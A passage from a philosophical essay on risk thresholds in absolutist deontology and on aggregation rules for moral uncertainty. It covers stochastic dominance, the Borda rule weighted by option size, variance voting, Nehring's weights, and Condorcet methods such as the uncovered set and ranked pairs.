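But if there were a hundred such skiers, you could still shoot only one, and 990 people would die. Huemer's own test case is a criminal justice system with an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of that, which is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. This seems more than careful enough, but if each conviction carried a risk of 0.005%, the joint risk would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction. In a large society, the threshold would rule out almost any system of criminal trials.

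Anyone who gives this reply must also specify whose acts belong to the plan. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof has to rise with each conviction anywhere in the country. If only the agent's own past acts count, the standard depends on who is on the jury. A new jury might need only 95% confidence in the defendant's guilt, while one that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%. It is hard to see why a defendant's verdict should depend on how much risk the jurors have already taken with other people.

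Even when we know which acts to include, the verdict can depend on how we divide the possibilities. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) uses "discounting" to mean ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities, including small chances of violating a duty. Suppose you shoot both skiers and ignore any possibility below 5%. There is a 3.84% chance that only the first is innocent, a 3.84% chance that only the second is, and a 0.16% chance that both are. You could ignore each of these possibilities separately, but you could not ignore the 7.84% chance that at least one skier is innocent.

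### Thresholds for each victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking what each individual can object to. If the ban on killing the innocent protects each person separately, the relevant risk is the risk to each person, not the chance that someone is wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so neither can object, and you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. The reply also fits criminal trials, where courts will almost certainly convict some innocent people but each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful conviction.

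The conflict remains when two acts endanger the same person. Each might carry a 4% chance of violating his rights, and the two together a 7.84% chance. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer, and thinks the more serious problem is that this version of the threshold makes it too easy to justify harm to large numbers of people. He imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. Joe may not impose more than a 10% risk of a rights-violation on anyone.

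| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are all non-combatants (10%) or all combatants (90%) | 10% | 50 |
| Have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

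The threshold rules out only the first tactic. If Joe had to choose between the first and the third, he would have to choose the third, which destroys a city.

The third tactic also shows that the verdict depends on how we divide an act. Suppose the computer displays the name of the city it has picked and waits for Joe to confirm. Confirming would expose everyone in that city to almost certain death, so he is not permitted to do it. But if the computer launches the missile without displaying the name, he is permitted to start the program. Dividing the attack into two steps makes the second step impermissible, although the same number of people would die either way.

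A defender could instead let people object after the event, based on what happened to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute among contractualists, who think the correct moral rules are those that no individual could reasonably reject. Some of them consider each person's prospects in advance, while others consider how things turn out for each person. The second approach would condemn the attack on the city, but it also makes criminal trials, and even driving, hard to justify, since somebody will almost certainly end up with a very strong objection.

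### Stochastic dominance

None of this explains why there should be a threshold at all, or why it should be 5% instead of 6%. Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle that is hard to reject. Option A stochastically dominates option B if it meets two conditions:

- for every degree of choiceworthiness x, A is at least as likely as B to have a choiceworthiness of x or more;
- for some x, A is more likely than B to do so.

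For example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads, because the two are equally likely to pay at least $1 and only the second can pay $2. Tarsney argues that you should never choose a dominated option, because any reason for choosing it is at least as strong a reason for choosing the option that dominates it.

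Tarsney applies this to a variant of his case about promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. You only vaguely remember promising, and you must choose between helping her and going to the game without being able to ask her. You believe that keeping promises is an absolute duty, so keeping one ranks above any ordinary benefit and breaking one ranks below any ordinary loss. He represents these ranks as +∞ and −∞, and supposes that, apart from any promise, you would get 20 from the game and 5 from painting.

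| Option | You promised | You didn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

The next table gives each option's probability of reaching each level of choiceworthiness when the probability that you promised is 0.5 and when it is 0.49.

| Choiceworthiness of at least | Help (0.5) | Game (0.5) | Help (0.49) | Game (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
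| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| +∞ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

At 0.5, helping Petunia is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach two of them, so you ought to help her. At 0.49, the game is slightly more likely to be worth at least 20, so helping her no longer dominates. Dominance therefore sets the threshold at exactly one half, without a separate stipulation. The infinities matter only for ranking the outcomes, so replacing them with 9,001 and −9,001 gives the same result.

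The threshold falls if you are less sure that you would enjoy the game. Suppose your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and the game is worth −10 if it loses. If q is the probability that you promised, the game is worth at least 20 with probability ⅔(1 − q), and helping Petunia is worth at least 20 with probability q. Helping her dominates when q is at least 0.4.

A threshold near one half is plausible for a forgotten promise, but not for a judge who thinks there is a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney replies that avoiding dominated options might not be the only requirement, so absolutists can add stricter ones, but they then need another justification for them.

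The argument also depends on giving a kept promise the value +∞. If keeping it were neutral, helping Petunia would be worth 5 whether or not you had promised. The game would have some chance of being worth 20, so helping would dominate only if you were certain that you had promised. Tarsney says that enough background uncertainty about the value of every option would make the infinite value unnecessary. This uncertainty could also lower the threshold, and lower it further for more serious violations.

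### Which choices are separate

Stochastic dominance doesn't solve the problem of the two skiers. With a threshold of one half, the conflict arises whenever p is between about 29% and 50%. If p is 40%, for example, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 64%.

Tarsney's solution, which he calls Minimalism, is to compare prospects only within a single choice. A combination of acts from different choices has no prospect of its own. Any moral status it has comes from its parts, so if you ought to fire each shot, you ought to fire both. He argues that this suits deontology, because a deontologist won't tell a lie now even to stop herself from telling five equally wrong lies later, so she does not add up violations across her choices.

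Jackson and Smith offer a further case against assessing the shots separately. Suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would have a joint risk above the threshold, yet it would be strange if you could permissibly kill them with two bullets but not with one.

Tarsney answers that one movement can carry out two choices. He imagines a device with four buttons. The red one sends your friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, the yellow one does both and the blue one does neither. You press only one button, but you decide both whether to lie and whether to steal. Tarsney tentatively suggests counting choices by what the agent can control independently. You can determine independently whether each skier dies, so you have two choices however many bullets you use.

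This settles how many choices there are, but not what they are. We could also divide the four outcomes by whether the first skier dies and whether the two skiers share the same fate, which you also control independently. But giving the skiers the same fate has no definite risk until you decide what that fate will be, so we can't apply a threshold to it separately. We need some reason to divide the outcomes by skier instead, and the natural reason is that each skier has his own claim not to be killed, which is a moral judgement rather than a fact about what you can control.

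Tarsney also considers a case in which you can kill both skiers with one bullet or spare them both, but can't shoot just one. You then make only one choice, so the joint risk counts and you may not shoot. He admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, because you may kill both skiers only if you could also have killed just one. It also violates contraction consistency, since removing two options you weren't going to take makes a third impermissible. On Kamm's view, an unused option could matter because of what would otherwise happen to the man you push, whereas here the missing options make no difference to what happens to either skier when you kill both.

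He accepts this drawback because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and defends that judgement with a series of cases. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand agents may each run such a risk, with different people at stake. One agent may presumably do the same a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. She may also press a master button with the same effect. If so, it is hard to deny that she may press it when the separate buttons are missing, when she knows that exactly ten of her targets are innocent, or even when she knows their names. But she would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

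Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object at the point where the separate buttons disappear. Pressing the master button would then be permissible only when the other thousand buttons were present. An agent could make it permissible by installing buttons she did not intend to use.

### Weighing risks instead

Huemer recommends replacing absolute prohibitions with a finite weight for each possible violation, in proportion to its probability. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 200 people. Shooting one skier then has an expected harm of 0.04 × 200, or 8 lives, and saves ten. Shooting both has an expected harm of 16 lives and saves twenty. Both figures for the pair are sums of those for each shot, so it doesn't matter whether we assess the shots separately or together. But on this view you may knowingly kill an innocent person to save more than 200 others.

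The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep the absolute ban while weighing risks. In its example, the value of saving lives approaches an upper limit of 100 as more people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so.

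Grouping matters again on this approach, because each additional life is worth less than the one before. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75. Each shot has an expected disvalue of 40, so shooting one skier is better than shooting neither, by 10. Shooting both has an expected disvalue of 80, so it is worse than shooting neither, by 5. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, since shooting the second skier is no longer worthwhile once you have shot the first. But whether ten people are worth saving at this risk depends on how many others you have already saved.

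### When the doubt is about morality

Tarsney's argument about Petunia works the same way whether you doubt that you made a promise or doubt that a promise made on strong painkillers is binding. His four-button example shows that moral doubts can also cause the agglomeration problem. Suppose your credence that the white lie is wrong is 0.04, and your credence that the theft is wrong is also 0.04 and independent of the first. Lying alone or stealing alone has a P of 0.96, and doing both has a P of 0.9216. With a credence threshold of 0.95, you may not press the yellow button, which does both, if you treat the four buttons as one menu. If you decide about the lie and the theft separately, you may do both. The rule's earlier problem came from splitting an option into near-duplicates, whereas this one comes from combining acts.

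Moral doubts are often not independent, though, and the joint risk depends on how they are related.

| Source of the 4% doubt about each act | Probability that at least one act is wrong |
|---|---|
| One theory forbids both | 4% |
| Two independent moral questions | 7.84% |
| Two rival theories each forbid one | 8% |

The most important difference from factual uncertainty is that a single moral doubt can apply to every act. Huemer notes that many absolutists would let you kill an innocent person who poses a threat. Suppose you know that both skiers are innocent and have a credence of 0.04 in a theory that forbids killing them. If that theory is true, both shots are wrong, and if it is false, neither is. The joint risk is therefore still 4%, and the threshold permits you to shoot both. The risk would be the same if you shot a thousand innocent skiers, although you would have committed a thousand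 wrongful killings if the theory were true. A credence threshold can therefore be too strict about many small, unrelated doubts and too lenient about one doubt that applies to everything the agent does.

The every-theory rule avoids the conflict as long as each theory that permits two acts separately also permits them together. Even then, the any-theory rule can produce the conflict, because if one theory permits only the lie and another permits only the theft, the rule permits each act but not both.

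The defences of absolutism are also harder to use when the doubt is about morality. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's defence requires the prohibition to rest on what individuals can object to, and a morally uncertain agent may have some credence in prohibitions with a different basis. Tarsney's Minimalism relies on the deontological idea that we shouldn't trade off violations in one choice against violations in another, whereas utilitarianism assesses combinations of acts by their total consequences. An agent with credence in both kinds of theory therefore has to decide whether to treat the lie and the theft as one choice or two before she can apply her threshold, and the theories also differ on that.

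## Weighting options by size

If there is no single correct list of options, we could let an agent use any reasonable list but stop her from changing the verdict by dividing an option. Dividing a theory doesn't change the verdict when the parts' credences add up to the original credence and the parts agree with the original theory, as the two forms of Sophie's utilitarianism did. MacAskill and colleagues treat options the same way. They give every option a size, and when the agent splits an option, the sizes of its parts add up to the original size. They credit the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt.

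MacAskill has a reason to repair the Borda rule instead of replacing it. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he says he prefers the rule mainly because it satisfies Updating Consistency, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should not make the final ranking of options worse according to that theory. The Borda rule satisfies this condition because each theory gives every option a fixed score, so extra credence in a theory can only move the totals towards that theory's scores. This remains true when options have sizes, provided the sizes don't depend on the agent's credences in the theories.

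### Sharing a size

The sizes form a measure, which follows the same rules as probability. All the options together have size 1, and the size of two separate options combined is the sum of their sizes. Dividing an option therefore doesn't change its total size, just as drawing a new border on a map divides a region without enlarging it. But an option's size need not be the agent's credence that she will choose it.

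An option's Borda score on a theory is now the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. The rest of the rule is unchanged.

In Oddie's trolley case, suppose doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man each have size 1/3. Doing nothing beats each of the other two options by 20 points. Those two options have a combined size of 2/3, so doing nothing scores 20 × 2/3, or 13⅓. The table compares this menu with two menus that include a second way to flick the switch.

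| Option | One flick, three equal sizes | Two flicks sharing 1/3 | Two flicks, four equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13⅓ | 13⅓ | 15 |
| Flick the switch (each way) | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 12½ |
| Push the man | −30 | −30 | −40 |

When the two flicks split a third of the weight, no score changes and Sophie should still flick the switch, even if the split is unequal. But when each flick has a full share of its own, she should do nothing, as under the original rule.

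The Borda rule can't count infinitely many options, but it can add their sizes if the total is finite. For example, sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2. Weighting options by size would also stop extra versions of a harmless option from diluting a serious wrong in Barry and Tomlin's averages.

Weighting options by size doesn't help the rules that count permissions, because those rules don't count options. Alice's two near-duplicate ways of giving would still split their support, whatever sizes we assign.

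### What the sizes decide

MacAskill and colleagues note that their argument would work just as well if the three options started with unequal sizes. This is true of the effect of splitting, but the starting sizes can still change the verdict. Let a, b and c be the sizes of doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man. Then:

- doing nothing scores 20b + 20c
- flicking the switch scores 70c − 20a

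Since the sizes add up to 1, flicking the switch wins exactly when c, the size of pushing the man, is greater than 2/7 (about 0.286). So whether Sophie should save the five depends entirely on the size of an option that comes last on any assignment of sizes. Flicking the switch wins if that size is one third, just above the cut-off, but not if it is one quarter, just below it.

Now suppose an engineer installs a second switch that diverts the train onto the same side track. Unlike the earlier redescription, this gives Sophie a new option, but the two switches are morally equivalent under every theory. If the three original options keep one unit of size each and the new switch adds s units, pushing has a share of 1/(3 + s). Flicking a switch then wins only if s is less than one half.

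Measure therefore gives the rule information that a list of options lacks, namely whether an option is new or part of an existing one. But someone still has to decide whether the second switch divides the first one's share or adds its own. If new options always add shares, the engineer can change what Sophie should do about the five by installing a switch that makes no moral difference. He can't do this if options that every theory ranks equally split a single share.

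Even when the versions of an option share its size, dividing it can also change the verdict if one version is slightly worse than the other. In an earlier example, an agent had credence 0.6 in a theory that favours A and 0.4 in one that favours B. If A and B each have size 1/2, A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.1. Suppose she divides B into a good version and a slightly worse one, each with size 1/4, and both theories rank the worse version immediately below the good one. A still scores 0.1, but the good version of B gains 0.25 because both theories rank it above the worse version, so it scores 0.15 and wins.

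MacAskill and colleagues say that using a measure avoids the problem of how to individuate options, but for the Borda rule this holds only when the versions of an option are equally good. This is a serious limitation because almost any act has a slightly worse version. For example, Sophie can flick the switch while insulting someone, and Alice can give after an unnecessary delay.

### Rescaling theories by their spread

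Variance voting, which gives every theory's choiceworthiness numbers the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), handles slightly worse versions of an option better. A slightly worse version has almost the same number as the original, so if the two split the original's size between them, dividing the option hardly affects the variance.

Weighting options by size also solves the problem of equal versions. In the earlier example with options A, B, C and D, dividing D in two raised the variance from 54 to 59.2 on Theory 1 and to 66.2 on Theory 2. With weighting, each option counts towards the mean and variance in proportion to its size. On Theory 1, D is 10 away from the mean, so its squared distance is 100. It adds 25 to the variance as one option of size 1/4, and 12.5 twice as two options of size 1/8. On Theory 2, D adds 36 either way. Both means therefore stay at 10 and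 both variances at 54.

But the starting sizes matter here too. If D started with size 2/5 and the others with 1/5 each, the variances would be 59.2 and 66.2 before any split. With credences of 0.39 and 0.61, the agent should then choose A instead of D.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that all theories should have the same variance because of a principle of "equal say": incomparable theories should have influence only in proportion to the agent's credence in them. For example, an agent might be unsure whether to maximise total or average wellbeing. If we match the two theories' units in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real choice about population size, because adding a person to a populous world changes the total far more than the average. If we match them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every such choice. They think either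 way of matching units would unfairly favour one theory.

One might object that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. Those who favour treating theories fairly agree that fairness is no guide to how theories really compare. But if there is no fact about how two theories compare, we still need some way to combine them, and those who appeal to fairness want one that doesn't favour either theory.

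Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler method, which gives every theory the same range from its best option to its worst. Take two theories with equal credence:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

After rescaling, B wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each of the others. The Borda rule would produce a three-way tie because it doesn't account for the sizes of the gaps between options.

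Lockhart's method can handle duplicate options without a measure, since repeating a score doesn't change the highest or lowest one. But a single extreme option can change the verdict. Suppose Alice has credence 0.55 in a theory that scores giving at 10 and eating out at 0, and credence 0.45 in a theory that scores them at 0 and 10. Under Lockhart's method, she should give. She then realises she could steal bed nets from the charity's warehouse, which the first theory scores at −90 and the second at −10. The gap between giving and eating out is now a tenth of the first theory's range and half of the second's. She should now eat out, because 0.45 × 0.5 is more than 0.55 × 0.1. The first theory has less influence over how she spends her £20 because it condemns theft more strongly.

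Variance voting has the same problem if the three options are equally large, but not if the theft is small enough. If the other two options share the rest equally, Alice should give when the theft has size 1/1,000 but eat out when it has size 1/100. It is hard to imagine how she could find out which size is right.

### The case for variance

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that Lockhart's choice of range is arbitrary. We could instead equalise the distance from the mean to the best option, for example, or from the mean to the worst.

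MacAskill and colleagues argue that equalizing theories' ranges also gives some theories far too much influence. Suppose Sophie can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose value scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range across all possible decisions, lying is as bad on the second as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. On this approach, Sophie should not lie even if her credence in the absolute ban is only one in 100 million, because lying would still be as bad in expectation as condemning 100 people to agony.

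Normalizing by variance does better because theories that divide options into two extreme groups have a large variance for their range. Suppose one theory puts half of all options at 0 and half at 1, while another puts 98% at 0.5, 1% at 0 and 1% at 1. If we give the theories equal variances, the first theory's range becomes about a seventh of the second's. How much this helps Sophie depends on the share of options that utilitarianism counts as extreme, which in turn depends on the measure.

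They also offer two more general arguments for variance. The first starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on the decision if it rates all options equally. We can measure a theory's influence by how far its ratings are from being equal. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, and the theories that rate both options equally form a diagonal line. A theory that assigns −4 and 1 is five times as far from that line as one that assigns 3 and 4. For any fixed number of equally large options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so giving theories the same distance means giving them the same variance.

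The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. If we don't know how the agent's credence is divided among theories, a tiny increase in her credence in one theory should improve the expected result, measured by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof that only variance voting achieves this if we use the same scale to make the decision and to measure the improvement.

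Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, are more cautious about these arguments. They find that, under other reasonable assumptions, the first approach can support either the range or the average distance from the median, and the second can support the average difference between pairs of options. They tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both approaches can support, and because it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural.

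In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues suggest using variance to decide how much influence a theory with tied options should have under the Borda rule. Simple Kantianism ranks flicking the switch and pushing the man equally, so its Borda scores have a lower variance than those of Sophie's other theories. Equalising the variances multiplies its scores by about 1.15. Doing nothing then scores 16.4 and flicking the switch scores 15.1, so Sophie should do nothing and let the five die, even when there is only one way to flick the switch. Weighting options by measure would still prevent a split from changing this verdict.

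### Where the sizes come from

If we assign sizes by giving every option on the starting list the same size, the verdict depends on which list we start with. The principle of indifference in probability theory has the same problem. Under this principle, we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The probability that a hidden ball is red is then 1/2 if we list the possibilities as red and not red, but 1/3 if we list them as red, blue and green.

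Suppose we divide Sophie's options in stages, giving each part an equal share at every stage.

| How we divide the options | Do nothing | Flick | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | flick, 16⅔ to 13⅓ |
| Act or do nothing, then flick or push | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | do nothing, 10 to 7½ |
| Push or don't push, then flick or do nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | flick, 30 to 15 |

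All three methods end with the same three options, and whenever they divide an option, they correctly split its size among the parts. They differ only in where they start.

Critics of measure object that there may be no natural way to assign sizes that keeps morally irrelevant facts from affecting the verdict. Suppose we let physical facts settle the sizes, for example by counting an option as larger if more bodily movements would carry it out. A longer railing gives Sophie more places from which to push the man, so it could raise the size of pushing above 2/7. She should then push him to save the five if the bridge is long, but not if it is short.

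We could try to avoid such facts by describing options only in morally relevant terms. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney represents an option as a list of non-normative properties, such as whether the agent believes it would break a promise. If the direction of a flick is not on the list, flicking left and flicking right are the same option. He admits that he has not fully worked out which properties should distinguish options. Even if we knew which properties did, and so which options there are, we would still need to know how large each option is.

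Since options are propositions, we could use the agent's credences in them as sizes. This avoids the problem of choosing a starting list, because Sophie's credence that she will flick the switch is the sum of her credences that she will flick it left and right. But suppose she finds pushing people in front of trains repugnant and is almost certain she won't do it. Pushing then has a size close to zero. Under the Borda rule, she should therefore do nothing rather than flick the switch, because she is reluctant to push the man.

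Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this proposal for a different reason. Her credences change as she learns and makes decisions, so the sizes would change too. She might have to choose an option knowing that the new sizes would then make her wish she had chosen another. They propose using her fundamental prior instead, the credences she would have before any evidence. Some philosophers think rationality constrains these credences, while others regard them as brute facts about her psychology.

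A fundamental prior doesn't change, and when an option is divided, its prior probability is divided correctly too. But it doesn't seem relevant to whether Sophie should save the five. Two people could have the same evidence, options and credences in moral theories, yet receive different verdicts because of what they would have expected before they had any evidence. This seems just as arbitrary as letting the verdict depend on the length of the bridge.

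### The menu or every conceivable option

So far, Sophie has compared each option only with the others available to her, which is called narrow scoring. Broad scoring compares each option with every conceivable option, available or not. When the engineer installs a second switch, the broad scores don't change, because using it was already a conceivable option. Removing an applicant from Jason's shortlist doesn't change the other applicants' scores either, as long as each theory's ranking is fixed.

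Broad Borda scores are much harder to calculate. When a theory ranks one option above another, the gap between their broad scores is about twice the share of conceivable options that lie between them, and nobody knows what that share is. Suppose utilitarianism places 3% of conceivable options between flicking the switch and doing nothing, while the two Kantian theories each place 1% there. Sophie should then flick the switch, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. If the percentages were reversed, she should do nothing.

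This is one of the two main reasons MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose narrow scoring. The other is that it better handles theories on which some options are incomparable. They admit that narrow scoring violates the outcast condition, as in Jason's case, and say it would be reasonable to prefer broad scoring for that reason.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad scoring, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. They show that any narrow method of rescaling theories can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. They also think narrow scoring ignores how much is at stake. For example, whether to tell a small lie may matter very little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow variance voting gives both theories the same spread.

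The book replies that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision. I find this less convincing for interval-scale theories, which can compare the stakes of different decisions by their own standards. A Kantian theory can imply that this lie matters more than most choices, and a utilitarian theory can imply that it matters less, even if the theories share no unit. Narrow scoring discards this information. The Borda rule similarly discards the sizes of the gaps between options, which is why the book does not use it for interval-scale theories.

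Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad scoring is hard to use, but say they are looking for what makes a decision correct, not for a practical procedure. For theories that assess an option differently on different menus, as in Horton's case of the two children, they average each theory's variance over all the menus the agent might face, weighted by her prior probability of facing them. This makes broad scoring more coherent, but the verdict then depends even more on a prior that she may have no way to know.

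### Weights from the rankings

Sizes can also come from how voters rank the options, rather than from the options themselves or the agent's expectations. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) keeps the Borda rule's head-to-head margins but takes a weighted average of them, with weights that can change with the rankings. He shows that if a rule never selects an option when another option, or a lottery over options, does better in the head-to-head comparisons, then it must choose options with the highest weighted average for some set of weights.

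He sees the ordinary Borda rule's equal weighting of options as a serious weakness, because adding enough slightly worse versions of an option can make that option win, however small the credence in its favour. If an agent has credence 0.99 in a theory that favours A and 0.01 in one that favours B, adding 99 slightly worse versions of B makes B win.

Nehring proposes two conditions on the weights to prevent such results. First, an option gets no weight if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Second, adding or removing members of a group of clones doesn't change the group's total weight, as long as at least one member remains. Weighting each option by the share of voters who rank it first satisfies both conditions. Under moral uncertainty, this share is the agent's credence that the option is best.

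In the trolley case, doing nothing has a weight of 0.6, flicking the switch has 0.4 and pushing the man has 0. Doing nothing scores 8 and flicking the switch scores −12, so Sophie should do nothing. If two equally good ways to flick the switch share the 0.4, the scores don't change. Adding ways to push the man doesn't change them either. In Jason's case, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and applicant C still has the highest score, with 6 against −4 for each of the others.

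These weights depend on the theories and credences the agent already has, so she doesn't need to know the length of the bridge or what she would have expected before any evidence. But they create problems of their own. Suppose an agent has these credences:

- 0.51 in a theory that ranks A, then B, then C
- 0.29 in a theory that ranks B, then C, then A
- 0.20 in a theory that ranks C, then B, then A

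B and C are clones. A beats B by 51 to 49, but B wins under Nehring's rule because it does much better than A against C. Without C, A wins, so the rule is not fully independent of clones. Nehring proves full independence only for groups in which voters are evenly divided between every pair of clones. He argues that the change of winner is justified in this kind of case because the comparison with C is evidence for B.

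Now suppose the agent loses confidence in the third theory and moves its 0.20 credence to the second. Every remaining theory ranks B above C, so C loses its weight and only A and B count. A wins by 51 to 49, even though the credence moved from a theory that ranks B second to one that ranks it first. Nehring concedes that such reversals are counterintuitive, but argues that support for B can reasonably affect the choice in two ways, by improving B's ranking and by changing which comparisons matter.

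## Rules that ignore duplicates, and what they give up

Nehring's weights protect the Borda rule from many duplicates by controlling how much each option counts. An agent could instead compare options two at a time, without counting options at all. She would compare her credence in theories that prefer the first option with her credence in theories that prefer the second. A third option doesn't change the result, whether or not it duplicates one of the two. Duplicates affect the Borda rule only because it adds up these pairwise comparisons.

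### Winning every comparison

An option that beats each of the others in these comparisons is called a Condorcet winner. A rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is called a Condorcet extension. In Julia's case, the retrial is the Condorcet winner.

MacAskill and colleagues compare these rules with the Borda rule by imagining a tennis tournament. Player A beats everyone, but always in a final tiebreaker. Player B loses to A by two points and beats everyone else easily. A Condorcet extension ranks A first, while the Borda rule, which in effect counts points, ranks B first. They don't find it obvious which approach is right for moral uncertainty.

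In Oddie's trolley case, doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing the man by 60 to 40. Under a Condorcet extension, Sophie should therefore do nothing, however many ways there are to flick or push. The verdict is stable, but it means she should let the five die even when there is only one way to flick the switch.

Any rule that is independent of clones has this consequence if, when there are only two options, it picks the one favored by the greater credence. Flicking and pushing are clones because no theory ranks doing nothing between them. Doing nothing wins against flicking alone, and adding pushing can't change that.

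### The uncovered set

Often there is no Condorcet winner. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane is a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. There are 100 soldiers on each side, and she has four options:

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills 10 enemy civilians but no soldiers
- B: bomb an ammunition factory, which kills 10 enemy engineers and leads to the deaths of 10 soldiers on each side
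- C: make no attack in advance, so that 25 soldiers on each side die
- D: arm her soldiers much more heavily, so that 5 of them and all 100 enemy soldiers die

Her credences are as follows:

- utilitarianism, 5/16: A, B, C, D
- partialist consequentialism, which ignores the deaths of enemy soldiers, 3/16: D, A, B, C
- mild non-consequentialism, 3/16: D, A, C, B
- moderate non-consequentialism, 4/16: B, C, D, A
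- thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, 1/16: C, D, B, A

The table gives each option's margin over the others, in sixteenths.

| Option | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| B | −6 | – | 8 | 2 |
| C | −6 | −8 | – | 4 |
| D | 6 | −2 | −4 | – |

Every option loses to at least one other. Tarsney proposes that in such cases the agent may choose anything in the McKelvey uncovered set. Option X covers option Y if it meets two conditions:

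- X beats Y
- X does at least as well as Y against every other option, so it beats whatever Y beats, and beats or ties with whatever Y ties with

An option is in the uncovered set if no other option covers it. In *Uncovered Sets*, Duggan (2011) distinguishes three main definitions of covering, which differ only when some options tie.

In Jane's case, B covers C because B beats both C and D, and D is the only option that C beats. Nothing covers the other three. For example, A beats B but doesn't cover it, because B beats D and A loses to D. Jane may therefore choose A, B or D.

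Now suppose there are two equally good ways to arm the soldiers, so that D becomes two options. The two versions tie with each other, and each has the same margins against A, B and C as D had. B still covers C, and nothing covers A, B or either version of D, so Jane's permissions are unchanged. The Borda result does change. With four options, A wins with a score of 6 against 4 for B. Adding the second version of D lowers A's score by 6 and raises B's by 2, so B wins by 6 to 0, and Jane should bomb the factory instead of the hospital.

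The uncovered set ignores exact duplicates. Whether option X covers option Y depends on whether X does at least as well as Y against every other option, and a duplicate only repeats a comparison already made.

The uncovered set satisfies expansion consistency. An option that is uncovered on each of two menus is also uncovered on the combined menu, because any option that covered it there would also cover it on whichever smaller menu contained them both. But the uncovered set violates contraction consistency. Jason's three applicants beat each other in a cycle, so he may hire any of them. If A withdraws, he may no longer hire C, because B beats C.

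It can also violate the outcast condition. Suppose V beats X, Y and Z; U beats V and Z; X beats U and Z; and Y beats X and U. Z beats only Y. Z is the only covered option, but if we delete Z, Y covers X.

### Ranked pairs and the Schulze method

Permitting all three of Jason's applicants doesn't help him choose between them. Other Condorcet extensions are more decisive because they use the sizes of the margins. The simplest is the Simpson–Kramer method, which selects the option whose biggest defeat is smallest. In Jane's case, the biggest defeats of A, B, C and D are 6, 6, 8 and 4, so the method selects D.

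The Simpson–Kramer method ignores exact duplicates but not all clones. Suppose Alice has credence 0.46 in a theory that favours eating out, and 0.18 in each of three theories that favour giving. Giving wins by 54 to 46. She then divides giving into giving openly, giving anonymously and giving in a friend's name. The three theories rank these versions in a cycle, and the fourth theory ranks them equally. Each version now loses to another by 18 points, while eating out loses to each of them by only 8. The method therefore selects eating out, because its worst defeat is the smallest, although it loses every comparison.

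Nehring (2023) gives an example with the same structure in *Impartial Ordinalism*. Tideman's method of ranked pairs avoids the problem. We list the victories from largest to smallest and accept each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the option with no accepted defeat. For Alice, we accept two of the three victories between ways of giving, reject the third, and then accept all three victories over eating out, so some way of giving wins.

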